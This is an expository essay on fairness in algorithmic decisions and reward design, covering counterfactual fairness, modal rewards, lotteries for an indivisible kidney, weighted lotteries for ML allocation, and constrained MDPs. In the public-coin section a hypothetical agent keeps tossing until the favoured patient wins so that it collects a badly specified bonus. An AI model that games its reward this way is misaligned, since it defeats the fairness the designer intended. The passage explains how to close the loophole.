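
Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from entrance-test scores, earlier grades, race and sex. They believed that race and sex affected all the scores and grades, so a fair predictor could not use any of the observed inputs directly.

They therefore built two predictors from inferred quantities. One assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", that affects the test score and both sets of grades, and used an estimate of it. The other worked out how much of each student's test score and earlier grades race and sex could predict, and used only the remainder. They trained on 80 per cent of the data and measured the error on the rest:

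| Predictor | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Test score and earlier grades only | 0.894 |
| Remainders after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors have errors about 5 and 6 per cent higher than the predictor that uses everything. This probably overstates the real loss of accuracy, since the experiment measures error against first-year grades that the researchers consider biased.

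They also simulated how the two ordinary models' predictions for the same students would have changed with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, somewhat more for the model with all inputs than for the one without race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either. The simulation assumes that the "knowledge" model is true, so it can't be evidence for that model. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) replaces the imagined change of race or sex with a different kind of counterfactual, and reports that on the same data this can lead to different conclusions about which models to use.

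### Which inputs people consider fair

Another way to choose the permitted inputs, besides using a causal model, is to ask people which ones are fair. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. In a series of surveys, the researchers asked 576 people about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They asked whether it was fair to use each of ten inputs, such as current charges, school record or friends' criminal history, in deciding on bail.

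A majority judged half of the inputs unfair. In a pilot survey, people explained their judgments most often by relevance, which they cited in 74 per cent of responses. Reliability and whether the input causes reoffending each came up in more than 40 per cent. The researchers proposed eight properties, including these three, privacy, and whether the person being assessed had any choice about the input. A single simple classifier used people's ratings of these properties to predict whether they would call an input fair, with more than 85 per cent accuracy. The two properties closest to discrimination, whether an input is caused by group membership and whether it leads to unequal outcomes, were the only ones that did not contribute significantly to the prediction.

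People often disagreed about particular inputs, mainly because they disagreed about the facts, especially what causes what. Once they agreed on an input's properties, they tended to agree on whether it was fair to use. This is encouraging because evidence can settle factual disputes, but it also means that the public will disagree about the causal model that counterfactual fairness relies on.

Other surveys have similar findings. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a systematic review, reports that people consider inputs fairest when they relate directly to the decision. Judgments also depend on who is asked. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) cites a finding that women were less likely than men to want gender included in a system that recommends courses. A survey about inputs can't show whether people care more about inputs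 than about results, and findings about bail may not apply to hiring. A company could still use such judgments to draw up its list of permitted inputs, but it would face the same problem as before if it tried to enforce the list through rewards.

### What was possible and what the program would have done

Skalse and Abate study another kind of requirement that goes beyond what actually happens. They call a task modal if it depends on what the agent could have done. Their main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state", which an agent can obey without ever returning.

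A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the state, the action and the whole transition function τ, which determines what is possible in the environment. Their Theorem 3 shows that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

The first part holds because, for a fixed τ, we can define R(s, a) as R◇(s, a, τ). The second part follows from the definition of "vacuous", which means that some ordinary reward matches in every environment. So the theorem alone doesn't determine which modal tasks have no such reward, and we have to check each task separately.

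Suppose the delivery company wants its program to archive old applications, but only where a clerk could reopen them. Archived files can be reopened in one branch, while trying to reopen them in the other does nothing. One policy keeps every file open, and another archives every file and leaves it there. Neither policy tries to reopen anything, so each produces the same events in both branches, and its return under any ordinary reward is the same in both. The company prefers archiving in the first branch and keeping the files open in the second, so no ordinary reward can express both preferences.

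A designer who knows the branch can write a suitable reward for it. Skalse and Abate find this unsatisfactory because she would have to list by hand every state from which return is possible, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments that nobody has mapped. They sketch, but haven't implemented, an algorithm that learns how well the agent could do at side tasks, such as returning to the start, and feeds these estimates into the main reward.

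A modal reward would not help with the hiring rule, by the first part of Theorem 3. The transition function is fixed in the training population, so any modal reward is equivalent to some ordinary reward, and the two hiring rules tie under all ordinary rewards. The program *could* have hired any applicant under either rule, but the company needs to know whether it *would* have hired a green applicant if she had been blue. That depends on the policy's choice in a state that never occurs, and a modal reward does not depend on that choice.

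### Whether equal hiring rates would be enough

All this would matter less if counterfactual fairness depended only on outcomes. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it does. Demographic parity requires the same distribution of decisions in every group, which here means equal hiring rates.

The paper argues for both directions. If a decision is counterfactually fair and the background factors are independent of the protected attribute, averaging over applicants gives the same distribution of decisions in each group. For the other direction, it takes any predictor that satisfies parity and treats its output as the estimate of the background factor. A new predictor repeats this estimate, so changing the attribute can't change its output.

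Silva accepts the first direction in the special case where the decision uses only such independent factors, but rejects the second. In his view, labelling an output a background factor doesn't make it one of the causes of a person's test score. To adapt his counterexample to the driving test, suppose blue scores average 70 and green scores 60, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the program hires everyone who scores above their own group's average. It hires half of each group, so parity holds. A green applicant with a score of 65 gets the job. Would she have got it if she had been blue?

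Whether the program would have hired her as a member of the other group depends on the correlation between the score a person gets as a member of one group and the score the same person would get as a member of the other. If the correlation is 1, she would have scored 75 and the program would certainly have hired her. If it is 0.5, her chance would have been about 61 per cent, and if it is 0, 50 per cent. The hiring rates are the same in all three cases. No experiment can measure the correlation, since nobody takes the test as a member of both groups.

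Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their claim concerns a designer who can choose the model afterwards. That claim seems too weak to support their paper's title, because a company that is free to choose its own account of how ethnicity affects test scores can justify almost any rule with equal hiring rates.

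The first direction can fail too. Suppose the groups are religions, and people adopt the religion of the district where they grow up and never move away. Postcode then causes group membership rather than the reverse, so counterfactual fairness permits the rule "reject this postcode", even though it hires every blue applicant and no green one. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this wrong should add postcode to the protected attributes.

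Rosenblatt and Witter also repeated the law-school experiment. The predictions from estimated knowledge passed a statistical test for parity, but those from the remainders clearly failed it. Silva replies that the method was applied to a causal model that may be wrong, which is not a flaw in the definition. Rosenblatt and Witter also tested a simple method that gives each student the same rank in the whole population as in the student's own group. Its error was 0.921, compared with 0.936 for estimated knowledge and 0.908 for the remainders. The simple method and estimated knowledge both satisfied parity, but they ranked individual Black men very differently.

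If Rosenblatt and Witter were right, the company could replace its procedural rule with a constraint on outcomes. Hiring rates are linear in the occupancy measure, so thresholds on expected returns can make them equal. Both rules in the table would fail this constraint, and nobody would need to know which one the program was following. If Silva is right, as the driving test suggests, equal rates can't prove that a program is counterfactually fair. Where the permitted inputs should be independent of group, unequal rates are still a useful warning that either the program or the causal model is wrong.

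### Doubts about changing someone's race

A more basic objection is that "the same applicant, but of another race" may not describe anything definite. Race affects where people grow up, how others treat them and much else, so it is unclear which of these to change and which to hold fixed. Rosenblatt and Witter cite Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), who conclude that counterfactual fairness may require an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

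Kusner and colleagues reply that an imagined change of race is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be feasible even if making them all together is not. For example, researchers have randomised the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Silva also argues that race being complex doesn't mean it can't be a cause. These replies make it plausible that race has effects, but they don't settle which changes the formula should include, and two companies could reasonably answer differently.

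If the objection succeeds, the formula doesn't state a definite requirement, and no reward, constraint or additional data could express it. The company could still keep ethnicity out of the files, or require equal hiring rates. It could also test the program with invented applications that are identical except for ethnicity. These applications would fill the two empty rows of the table, so the rules would no longer have the same occupancy measure and thresholds could separate them. The test would detect a program that reacts to the ethnicity in the file, but not the 10 points of coaching, because the invented blue and green applicants would have the same test score.

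## One indivisible good and two equal claims

A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The council in the grants example could treat its two households alike by paying for both or for neither, but the hospital can give Ann and Bob the same result only by throwing the kidney away. Many people think the hospital should toss a fair coin, and that this is better than giving the kidney to Ann outright, even though the outcome in which Ann gets it is no worse than the one in which Bob does.

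Diamond (1967) used an example of this kind in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* to challenge a well-known argument for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximise total well-being. Tossing a coin for the kidney gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake", which he doesn't get if the kidney simply goes to Ann.

An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss the coin. If a transplant is worth 10 whoever receives it, the coin is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving the kidney to Ann or giving it to Bob. Adding a penalty for inequality doesn't help. If the designer subtracts 4 whenever one patient gets a kidney and the other doesn't, all three plans are worth 6, because one patient always goes without. A penalty above 10 makes it best to throw the kidney away. The penalty depends only on who ends up with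 a kidney, so it adds no value for giving Ann and Bob equal chances.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the independence axiom

Diamond was criticising a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It is about lotteries, meaning plans that give each possible outcome a definite probability. Harsanyi assumed that every person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences obey them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that, apart from a constant, society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

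W(p) = w₁U₁(p) + w₂U₂(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p)

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility from lottery p. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that Sen and others have objected to Harsanyi's use of this result to defend utilitarianism. The mathematics carries over to reinforcement learning, where Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a policy ordering built from several rewards only if the ordering follows a weighted sum of them.

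With equal weights, giving the kidney to Ann brings her one unit of utility, and the coin brings each patient half a unit. The sums are the same. To avoid this conclusion, Diamond rejected the assumption that society's preferences obey the independence axiom. For all lotteries p, q and r, and every probability α above 0, this axiom requires that

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r

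Here ≽ means "is at least as good as", and the mixture αp + (1 − α)r yields p with probability α and r otherwise. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The chocolate is the same in both, so it gives her no reason to reverse her preference.

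Let p be "Bob gets the kidney", and let q and r both be "Ann gets the kidney". Since p and q are equally good, they must remain equally good after we mix each half and half with r. Mixing p with r gives the fair coin, while mixing q with r gives Ann the kidney for certain. So tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving Ann the kidney.

The reasoning is hard to fault when each branch is considered separately. On heads, Ann gets the kidney under both plans. On tails, Bob gets it under the coin plan and Ann gets it under the other, and those outcomes are equally good. Someone who still prefers the coin has to say that its value lies in a relation between the branches, namely that whoever loses in one would have won in the other.

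### Which condition for a Markov reward fails

Bowling and colleagues give five conditions that a preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to represent it. The preference ranks probability distributions over histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions in one run. Completeness requires the preference to rank every pair of distributions, with ties allowed. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Independence is the axiom above. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. These four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and together they guarantee that each history can be given a utility u such that one distribution is preferred to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

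The fifth condition is temporal γ-indifference, which the council's two households violated. Let t be a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and let t·A be the distribution A with that step placed in front of every history. There must be a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

where ∼ means "is exactly as good as". This allows the utility of a history to break up into a reward for its first step and the discounted utility of the rest:

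u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

A preference for the coin violates independence but need not violate any other condition. Suppose the hospital ranks plans by multiplying the number of kidneys Ann can expect by the number Bob can expect. The coin scores ½ × ½ = ¼, and giving the kidney to either patient outright scores 0. The ranking is complete and transitive because it orders plans by a single number, and continuous because that number changes smoothly with the probabilities. It also satisfies the temporal condition with γ(t) = 1. Both sides of the condition then contain the step t and the distributions A and B with the same probabilities, so each patient can expect the same number of kidneys on either side.

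The council could fix its temporal failure by recording the first decision, but memory alone won't help the hospital. Even if a reward depends on the whole history, its expected value is still an average over histories. If "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney" are worth the same, any lottery between them has that same expected value.

### Harsanyi's defence

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that independence applies to social decisions as much as to individual ones, and denied that lotteries promote fairness at all. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, disagree with him about this but think the argument can't go much further. They spend more time on his second objection, that artificial lotteries would be superfluous even if chance did make an allocation fair. People's lives already depend on accidents of birth and personal history, and Harsanyi asked why a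 "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few of us would think a random redistribution of everybody's genes fairer than what nature gave us.

Epstein and Segal accept the point about genes but draw a different conclusion. They hold that a lottery improves matters only when the options are equally good given everything that has happened so far. If we judge from a point before anyone had genes, nature's draw has already given everyone a chance, and a second draw may even make things worse. However, their theory doesn't determine which starting point to use.

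This gap matters because the hospital could give the kidney to whichever patient comes first in the alphabet, on the grounds that luck had already determined their surnames. Before the surnames were settled, each patient had an even chance. But the person who chose the rule may have known the names. Epstein and Segal quote Baldwin, the judge at the trial of a seaman called Holmes. After a shipwreck in 1841, Holmes had helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat without drawing lots. Baldwin thought lots were the fairest way to choose the victims, and the only way to guard against "partiality and oppression".

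A public toss offers that protection and an alphabetical rule doesn't. But Harsanyi could accept this as a reason for lotteries, because favouritism leads to bad outcomes in other cases. It wouldn't be a reason to prefer the coin in a hospital where everyone was known to be honest.

### Claims, and a fuller description of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome has a theory of why the coin would be fairer even there, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) bases its argument on it. On this theory, a person has a claim to a good when she is owed it for reasons of fairness, which may come from need, merit or desert. If Bob had a right to the kidney, the hospital would have to give it to him. If he merely stood to benefit from it, the hospital would only have to consider which choice produced the greatest total benefit.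 A claim differs from both because it can be outweighed and still remain.

Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital can't satisfy both, but an even chance gives each patient a "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney. Throwing the kidney away would also treat the claims equally, so fairness can't be the only thing the hospital cares about.

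The theory explains the preference for the coin but doesn't yet make it consistent with independence. Broome reconciles the two by describing the outcomes more fully. As Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) explain in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, "Ann gets the kidney by a fair procedure" and "Ann gets the kidney without one" become different outcomes, just as we distinguish getting money honestly from stealing it. If unfairness to the loser lowers an outcome's value by 2, the coin is worth 10 and giving the kidney to Ann outright is worth 8. The earlier derivation no longer works because giving her the kidney outright now leads to a different outcome from either result of the toss.

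If we can distinguish outcomes however we like, the axioms rule out nothing. Suppose an official prefers Ann to Bob, Bob to Carl and Carl to Ann. We can remove the cycle by treating "Ann gets it when Bob was the alternative" and "Ann gets it when Carl was the alternative" as different outcomes. A sensible limit is to distinguish two outcomes only if someone has a reason to care about the difference, apart from the preference itself. Bob could reasonably complain that he never had a chance, so a difference in fairness seems to qualify.

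A more technical problem is that the independence axiom covers every mixture of outcomes, including a plan that yields "Ann gets the kidney after winning a fair lottery" with certainty. No hospital can carry out that plan, because a lottery that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but say this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether we can do so without contradiction.

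They prefer a theory of chance-sensitive utility, in which the value V(z, P) of an outcome z may depend on the lottery P that produced it. The value of the lottery is then

Σ V(z, P) · P(z)

Because P appears both inside and outside V, the value need not be linear in the probabilities. The theory's proponents concede that it may be too permissive without further restrictions, so the worry that it is empty returns in another form.

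### Why not toss again?

Suppose the hospital tosses the coin and Ann wins. There is still one kidney and two patients with equal needs. If tossing was better than giving Ann the kidney before the toss, it would seem to be better now. The hospital should therefore toss again, and since the same reasoning applies after every toss, it will never operate.

The economist Mark Machina answered a similar charge against individuals in 1989. As Epstein and Segal describe his position, a person who cares about the risks in a plan should continue to count the risks she has already run, instead of evaluating what is left as if nothing had happened. They think the case is even stronger for social decisions. Let q be what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way, and let α be the probability of that. The later ranking ≽* of the remaining options r and s should satisfy

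r ≽* s if and only if αq + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)s

For the hospital, q is "Bob gets the kidney" and α is one half. If it tosses again only because Ann has won, then over the whole procedure she has one chance in four and Bob has three. The product of their chances is 3/16, which is less than the ¼ from giving her the kidney now. (A hospital that tossed again whoever won would make the chances even, but it would gain nothing over a single toss.)

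In a more elaborate example from the paper, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. Society multiplies the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the unit of health and give each person one unit of money. If person 1 wins and society multiplies the utilities afresh, it will prefer to give both units of money to person 2, since 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. Under the updated rule, society maximises u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂. The original plan then scores 172 and giving both units of money to person 2 scores 156, so society keeps to the plan.

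Machina's answer to the charge of endless tossing is a good one, but it requires the hospital to consider more than what it can still bring about. A standard reinforcement-learning agent considers only that, because the best action in a state depends only on the rewards that can still follow. To apply Machina's answer, an agent would have to commit to a whole plan at the start or keep a record of the branch that didn't happen.

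### Welfare that is not linear in the chances

Epstein and Segal replace independence with two other conditions. The first, mixture symmetry, is weaker than independence. It requires that if p and q are equally good for society, a mixture with probabilities ⅓ and ⅔ is as good as one with ⅔ and ⅓. The second, randomization preference, requires that if p and q are equally good for society, but some people prefer p and others q, an even mixture is better than either. This contradicts independence, under which the mixture would be as good as p or q. They also assume continuity and that a plan is better for society if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

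These conditions hold exactly when social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities that rises with each person's utility and favours balanced combinations over extreme ones. One family of such functions, for two people with positive expected utilities, is

W = λ(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂, with 0 ≤ λ < 1

We can check the formula on the kidney example by assigning a transplant a utility of 1 and no transplant a utility of 0. Giving the kidney to Ann scores λ, and tossing a coin for it scores (1 + λ)/2, which is higher for any λ below 1. At λ = 1, the formula becomes the square of the sum of utilities, which ranks plans the same way the sum does, so the two options tie.

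The patients' attitudes to risk matter too. Bradley and Stefánsson derive a test from the assumption that a plan is better overall if it is better for each person. Suppose the prize is $100, and the planner thinks that giving it to one of Ann and Bob and nothing to the other is only as good as giving both $40. If Ann and Bob each value an even chance of the prize at $50, tossing a coin is better than giving it to one of them outright, because the chance is worth more than $40 to each. If they dislike risk so much that each values the chance at only $30, the coin is worse. So the coin is better only if the planner is more averse to inequality than the patients are to risk.

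A planner who only adds up benefits might avoid lotteries. Bradley and Stefánsson give an example using rank-dependent utility, a theory in which risk-averse people give less weight to uncertain gains. If a half chance counts for only a quarter, tossing a coin for the kidney is worth a quarter of a kidney to each patient, or half a kidney in total, while giving it to Ann is worth a whole kidney. On that theory, the case for the coin has to come from a concern for equality between the patients.

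A welfare function that depends only on expected utilities also can't account for whether people end up equally well off. Suppose two kidneys are on a flight that has an even chance of arriving, so Ann and Bob will either both get a transplant or both go without. Each has the same chance of a transplant as when they toss a coin for one kidney, so the function must rank the two situations equally. But only the coin toss leaves one of them worse off than the other. The council faced the same problem when it considered tossing one coin for both households or a separate coin for each.

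In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) study the conflict between ex ante fairness and independence for an individual who cares about somebody else. They first show that even a little concern for ex ante fairness can violate independence. I might prefer 8 for me and 5 for you to 7 each. But if I face that choice only when a coin lands heads, and tails gives me 1,000 and you nothing, I might prefer 7 each on heads, a reversal that independence forbids. They also point out that five leading economic models of fairness leave out ex ante fairness when they are extended to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

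Their impossibility theorem is about ex post fairness. Suppose I prefer a coin flip that makes us both rich or both poor to one that makes one of us rich and the other poor. Suppose also that my preferences over lotteries for myself don't depend on which of your outcomes goes with which of mine, and that I don't care whether a given outcome comes on heads or on tails. Exchanging your two outcomes in both lotteries turns each lottery into the other. By the second assumption, the exchange can't change my preference, so I must also prefer opposite outcomes to shared ones, which contradicts the first assumption.

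Wanting both kinds of fairness is still coherent. Fudenberg and Levine construct preferences that combine the average of the scores of the possible outcomes with the score of the average outcome. For a simple version, let the score be the number of transplants minus the gap between the patients, and give the two parts equal weight:

| Plan | Average of the outcome scores | Score of the average outcome | Combined |
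|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the kidney | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin decides between Ann and Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| An even chance that both or neither get one | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reward on outcomes can supply the first column of scores but not the second, which depends nonlinearly on the patients' chances. The drawback of combining the two columns is that I can no longer rank the lotteries for myself without knowing how my results are correlated with yours.

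### A public coin and a private one

Broome's redescription translates directly into rewards if the coin toss is an event in the environment. Suppose the agent can give the kidney to Ann, give it to Bob or toss a fair coin. After a toss, the state records the result, and the agent can follow it, go against it or toss again. A transplant earns 10, or 12 if the coin selected the recipient. With a discount factor of 0.99, giving the kidney away at once returns 10, while tossing and following the result returns 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Once the coin has landed, following the result is worth 12, tossing again 11.88 and going against it 10, so the agent tosses once and follows the result.

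This agent follows a deterministic policy, and the randomness comes from the coin. The designer has done what Broome suggests by making "Ann gets the kidney after winning the toss" a different outcome from "Ann gets the kidney", and giving it a higher reward.

The details of the bonus matter a good deal. Suppose the designer values Ann's transplant at 11 because she has a slightly better chance of surviving. After tails, giving Bob the kidney returns 12. If x is the return from tossing until heads comes up, then

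x = 0.99 × (0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × x)

so x is about 12.7. The agent will keep tossing until Ann wins, and the last toss in every history will be a fair one that the agent obeyed. The designer can close the loophole by paying the bonus only for obeying the *first* toss, which the state must then record. Giving Bob the kidney after tails is still worth 12, and no way of getting it to Ann is worth more than 11. Epstein and Segal's hospital also had to remember that Ann and Bob had already had their chance.

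Now suppose the environment contains no coin, and the designer wants the agent to choose privately between Ann and Bob with equal probabilities. When it picks Ann, the history records two patients and a transplant for Ann. The history would be identical if the agent always picked Ann, so a reward cannot give a bonus for choosing at random. As with rock, paper, scissors, a reward can make the lottery optimal only by making "always Ann" and "always Bob" optimal too. The designer can still prefer an even distribution of histories, because Bowling and colleagues consider preferences over distributions, but no reward can express that preference because it violates independence.

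A constraint that guarantees each patient at least an even chance would force the agent to randomise, but the designer would have to impose it in addition to the reward. It is often simpler to make the draw outside the agent, for example by having the agent call a random-number generator that keeps a public log. Somebody then has to check the generator, because a coin with two heads produces the same record as a fair coin that landed on heads. For the same reason, the designer must reward the agent for using a fair coin, not for the result. A public draw also gives Bob something he can inspect, whereas he can't tell from a single private decision in Ann's favour whether he ever had a chance.

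### Lotteries for jobs, benefits and medicines

Jain and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should change how organisations use machine learning. Employers, hospitals and welfare offices often use a program to score applicants and give the available places to the highest scorers. Building on Broome, Jain and colleagues argue instead that people with stronger claims should have better chances, and that everyone with a claim should have some chance. Selecting the top scorers meets neither condition, and an unweighted lottery fails the first. A lottery that draws one person at a time meets both if each person's chance in a round is their claim divided by the sum of the remaining claims. If Ann's claim is 0.51 and Bob's is 0.49, Ann has a 51% chance of being drawn first and Bob has a 49% chance.

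The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly in strength. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney and whose chances of survival are 0.99 and 0.01. The weighted lottery would give the kidney to the second patient in one draw out of a hundred, even though that patient would almost certainly die anyway. In response, they propose a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the strongest claimants and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off.

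A partial lottery deals with the extreme cases, but it gives up the principle that everyone with a claim gets a chance. Somebody just inside the band gets a chance, while somebody just below it, with a barely weaker claim, gets none. Broome made the same complaint about allocations without a lottery. A partial lottery is a sensible compromise between fairness and benefit, though it isn't quite what his theory requires.

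Jain and colleagues' other main argument is that the scores are uncertain. They tested this on Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. Of these, 44 per cent remained unemployed for at least a year. Suppose training places should go to the people who would otherwise stay unemployed that long. Giving places to the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3 per cent of the time, on average across three kinds of model. Drawing lots for half of the places among people near the cut-off lowered that figure by only 0.8 percentage points.

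Choosing people entirely at random would have been right about 44 per cent of the time, so the partial lottery lost roughly a twenty-fifth of the predictions' gain over random choice. The loss was small largely because the model couldn't distinguish well between people near the cut-off.

They also tried basing the lottery on disagreements between models. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They allocated the remaining places by lottery, with each person's chance proportional to the number of versions that ranked them in the top quarter. With one type of model, the random forest, 32 per cent of the places went into a lottery among 15 per cent of the people, with a loss of 0.2 points. An equally large lottery near the cut-off led to a loss of 0.6 points.

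These results show that the loss from a lottery can be small, but uncertainty alone isn't a reason to hold one. An official who cares only about placing as many of the right people as possible should still choose those with the highest estimates, however uncertain the estimates are. To justify even a small loss, she needs to believe that the people just below the line are owed a chance. Jain and colleagues reply that part of the apparent loss may not be real, since the estimates could be wrong about both the facts and people's claims.

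The argument is more persuasive when many organisations use similar software. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that over 60 per cent of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor of hiring tools, so one mistaken score can keep a person out of a whole industry. In one of their simulations, when there were more than two organisations and a partial lottery reduced expected utility by 2 per cent, over 20 per cent fewer people were rejected by every organisation.

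Repeated exclusion differs from Diamond's problem, however. Suppose two employers each have one job, and the same two people apply to both. If both employers use the same ranking, one applicant gets two offers and the other gets none. If each employer tosses its own coin, there is still an even chance that one applicant gets both offers. If the employers coordinate, each applicant gets exactly one. Coordination is better than separate coin tosses, and a single program that made both decisions could learn it from a Markov reward if the state included a record of the first offer. So the case for lotteries here depends on employers being unable to coordinate, as they usually are in a job market.

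Some philosophers reject the approach because nobody can measure the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation requires deciding what to measure, including one that maximises benefit. That is a fair reply, but a weighted lottery needs more precise information than a ranking does. If we double the strength of the strongest claim in a group, everyone's chances in the lottery change, but the ranking stays the same.

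Judges disagree with one another and with their own past rulings, but Jain and colleagues argue that this variation doesn't remove the need for lotteries. It doesn't follow the strength of people's claims, and social bias often concentrates the bad results on the same groups. Jain and colleagues don't want courts to use lotteries, though. Defendants don't compete for verdicts, so a court can give each of them one based on the evidence.

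## A clinic that must reserve a share of its places

A clinic has one treatment place a day and far more applicants, who belong to two groups, A and B. A place yields a benefit of 1 if it goes to someone from A and 0.6 if it goes to someone from B, perhaps because people in B live further away and miss more appointments. The clinic wants as much benefit as possible, but it has promised B at least 40 per cent of the places in expectation. Unlike the hospital with one kidney, the clinic doesn't value a lottery for its own sake and only has to meet this average.

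The program that hands out the places is in the same state every day and has two actions, "serve A" and "serve B". If x is B's share of the places, with later days discounted as before, the average benefit of a place is

(1 − x) × 1 + x × 0.6 = 1 − 0.4x

Every additional place for B lowers the average benefit, so the clinic should give B exactly 40 per cent of its places, for an average of 0.84. A stationary policy can do this by serving B with probability 0.4 each day.

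### Paying a bonus for serving group B

A designer who has only one reward to work with might add a bonus λ for every place that goes to B. (The usual name for such a fixed addition is a penalty term, even when it is a bonus.) The average reward becomes

1 − 0.4x + λx = 1 + (λ − 0.4)x

| Bonus λ | Optimal policies | B's share | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Always serve A | 0% | 1 |
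| Exactly 0.4 | Every policy | Anything from 0% to 100% | Anything from 1 to 0.6 |
| Above 0.4 | Always serve B | 100% | 0.6 |

When the bonus is exactly 0.4, the fair policy is optimal, but so is never serving B. No bonus makes the 40 per cent share the only optimum.

The clinic will give up 0.4 of benefit to serve B once more when B has 39 per cent of the places, just below the quota, but nothing when B has 41 per cent, just above it. A reward on states and actions, however, has to give a place for B the same value in both situations.

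### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A constrained MDP gives the two aims separate rewards. It has a main reward r₀, further rewards r₁ to rₙ, and a threshold θᵢ for each further reward rᵢ. The task is to find a policy that maximises expected return under r₀ while keeping expected return under each further reward rᵢ at or above θᵢ. For the clinic, r₀ is the benefit and r₁ is 1 for serving B and 0 for serving A. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 40 per cent share means a threshold of 4.

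Because expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure ν, this is a linear program:

maximise Σ ν(s,a) r₀(s,a)

subject to

Σ ν(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) ≥ (1 − γ)θᵢ for every i

Σₐ ν(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ ν(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′) for every s

ν(s,a) ≥ 0

Here μ is the distribution over starting states and P gives the transition probabilities. The equation for each state requires the time the policy spends there to equal the time from starting there plus the time from arriving from elsewhere. For the clinic, it requires only that the shares of A and B add up to one. Standard software solves such programs quickly, and dividing ν(s,a) by ν(s) turns the solution into a stationary policy.

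The Lagrangian moves the thresholds into the objective, with a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each:

L(ν,λ) = Σ ν(s,a) r₀(s,a) + Σᵢ λᵢ [Σ ν(s,a) rᵢ(s,a) − (1 − γ)θᵢ]

In the clinic this is 1 − 0.4x + λ(x − 0.4). Always serving A makes it 1 − 0.4λ, and always serving B makes it 0.6 + 0.6λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 0.4, where both equal 0.84, which is exactly the benefit per place of the best policy that meets the quota. Because the best multiplier is 0.4, raising the quota by one percentage point lowers the benefit by 0.004 per place.

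A designer who knows the best multiplier cannot, in general, solve a constrained MDP by adding it to the reward and solving an ordinary MDP. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that this works the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimum, so if the method worked, every constrained MDP would have one too, and the clinic's doesn't. The constrained optimum does maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but so do many other policies, and some of those break the constraint.

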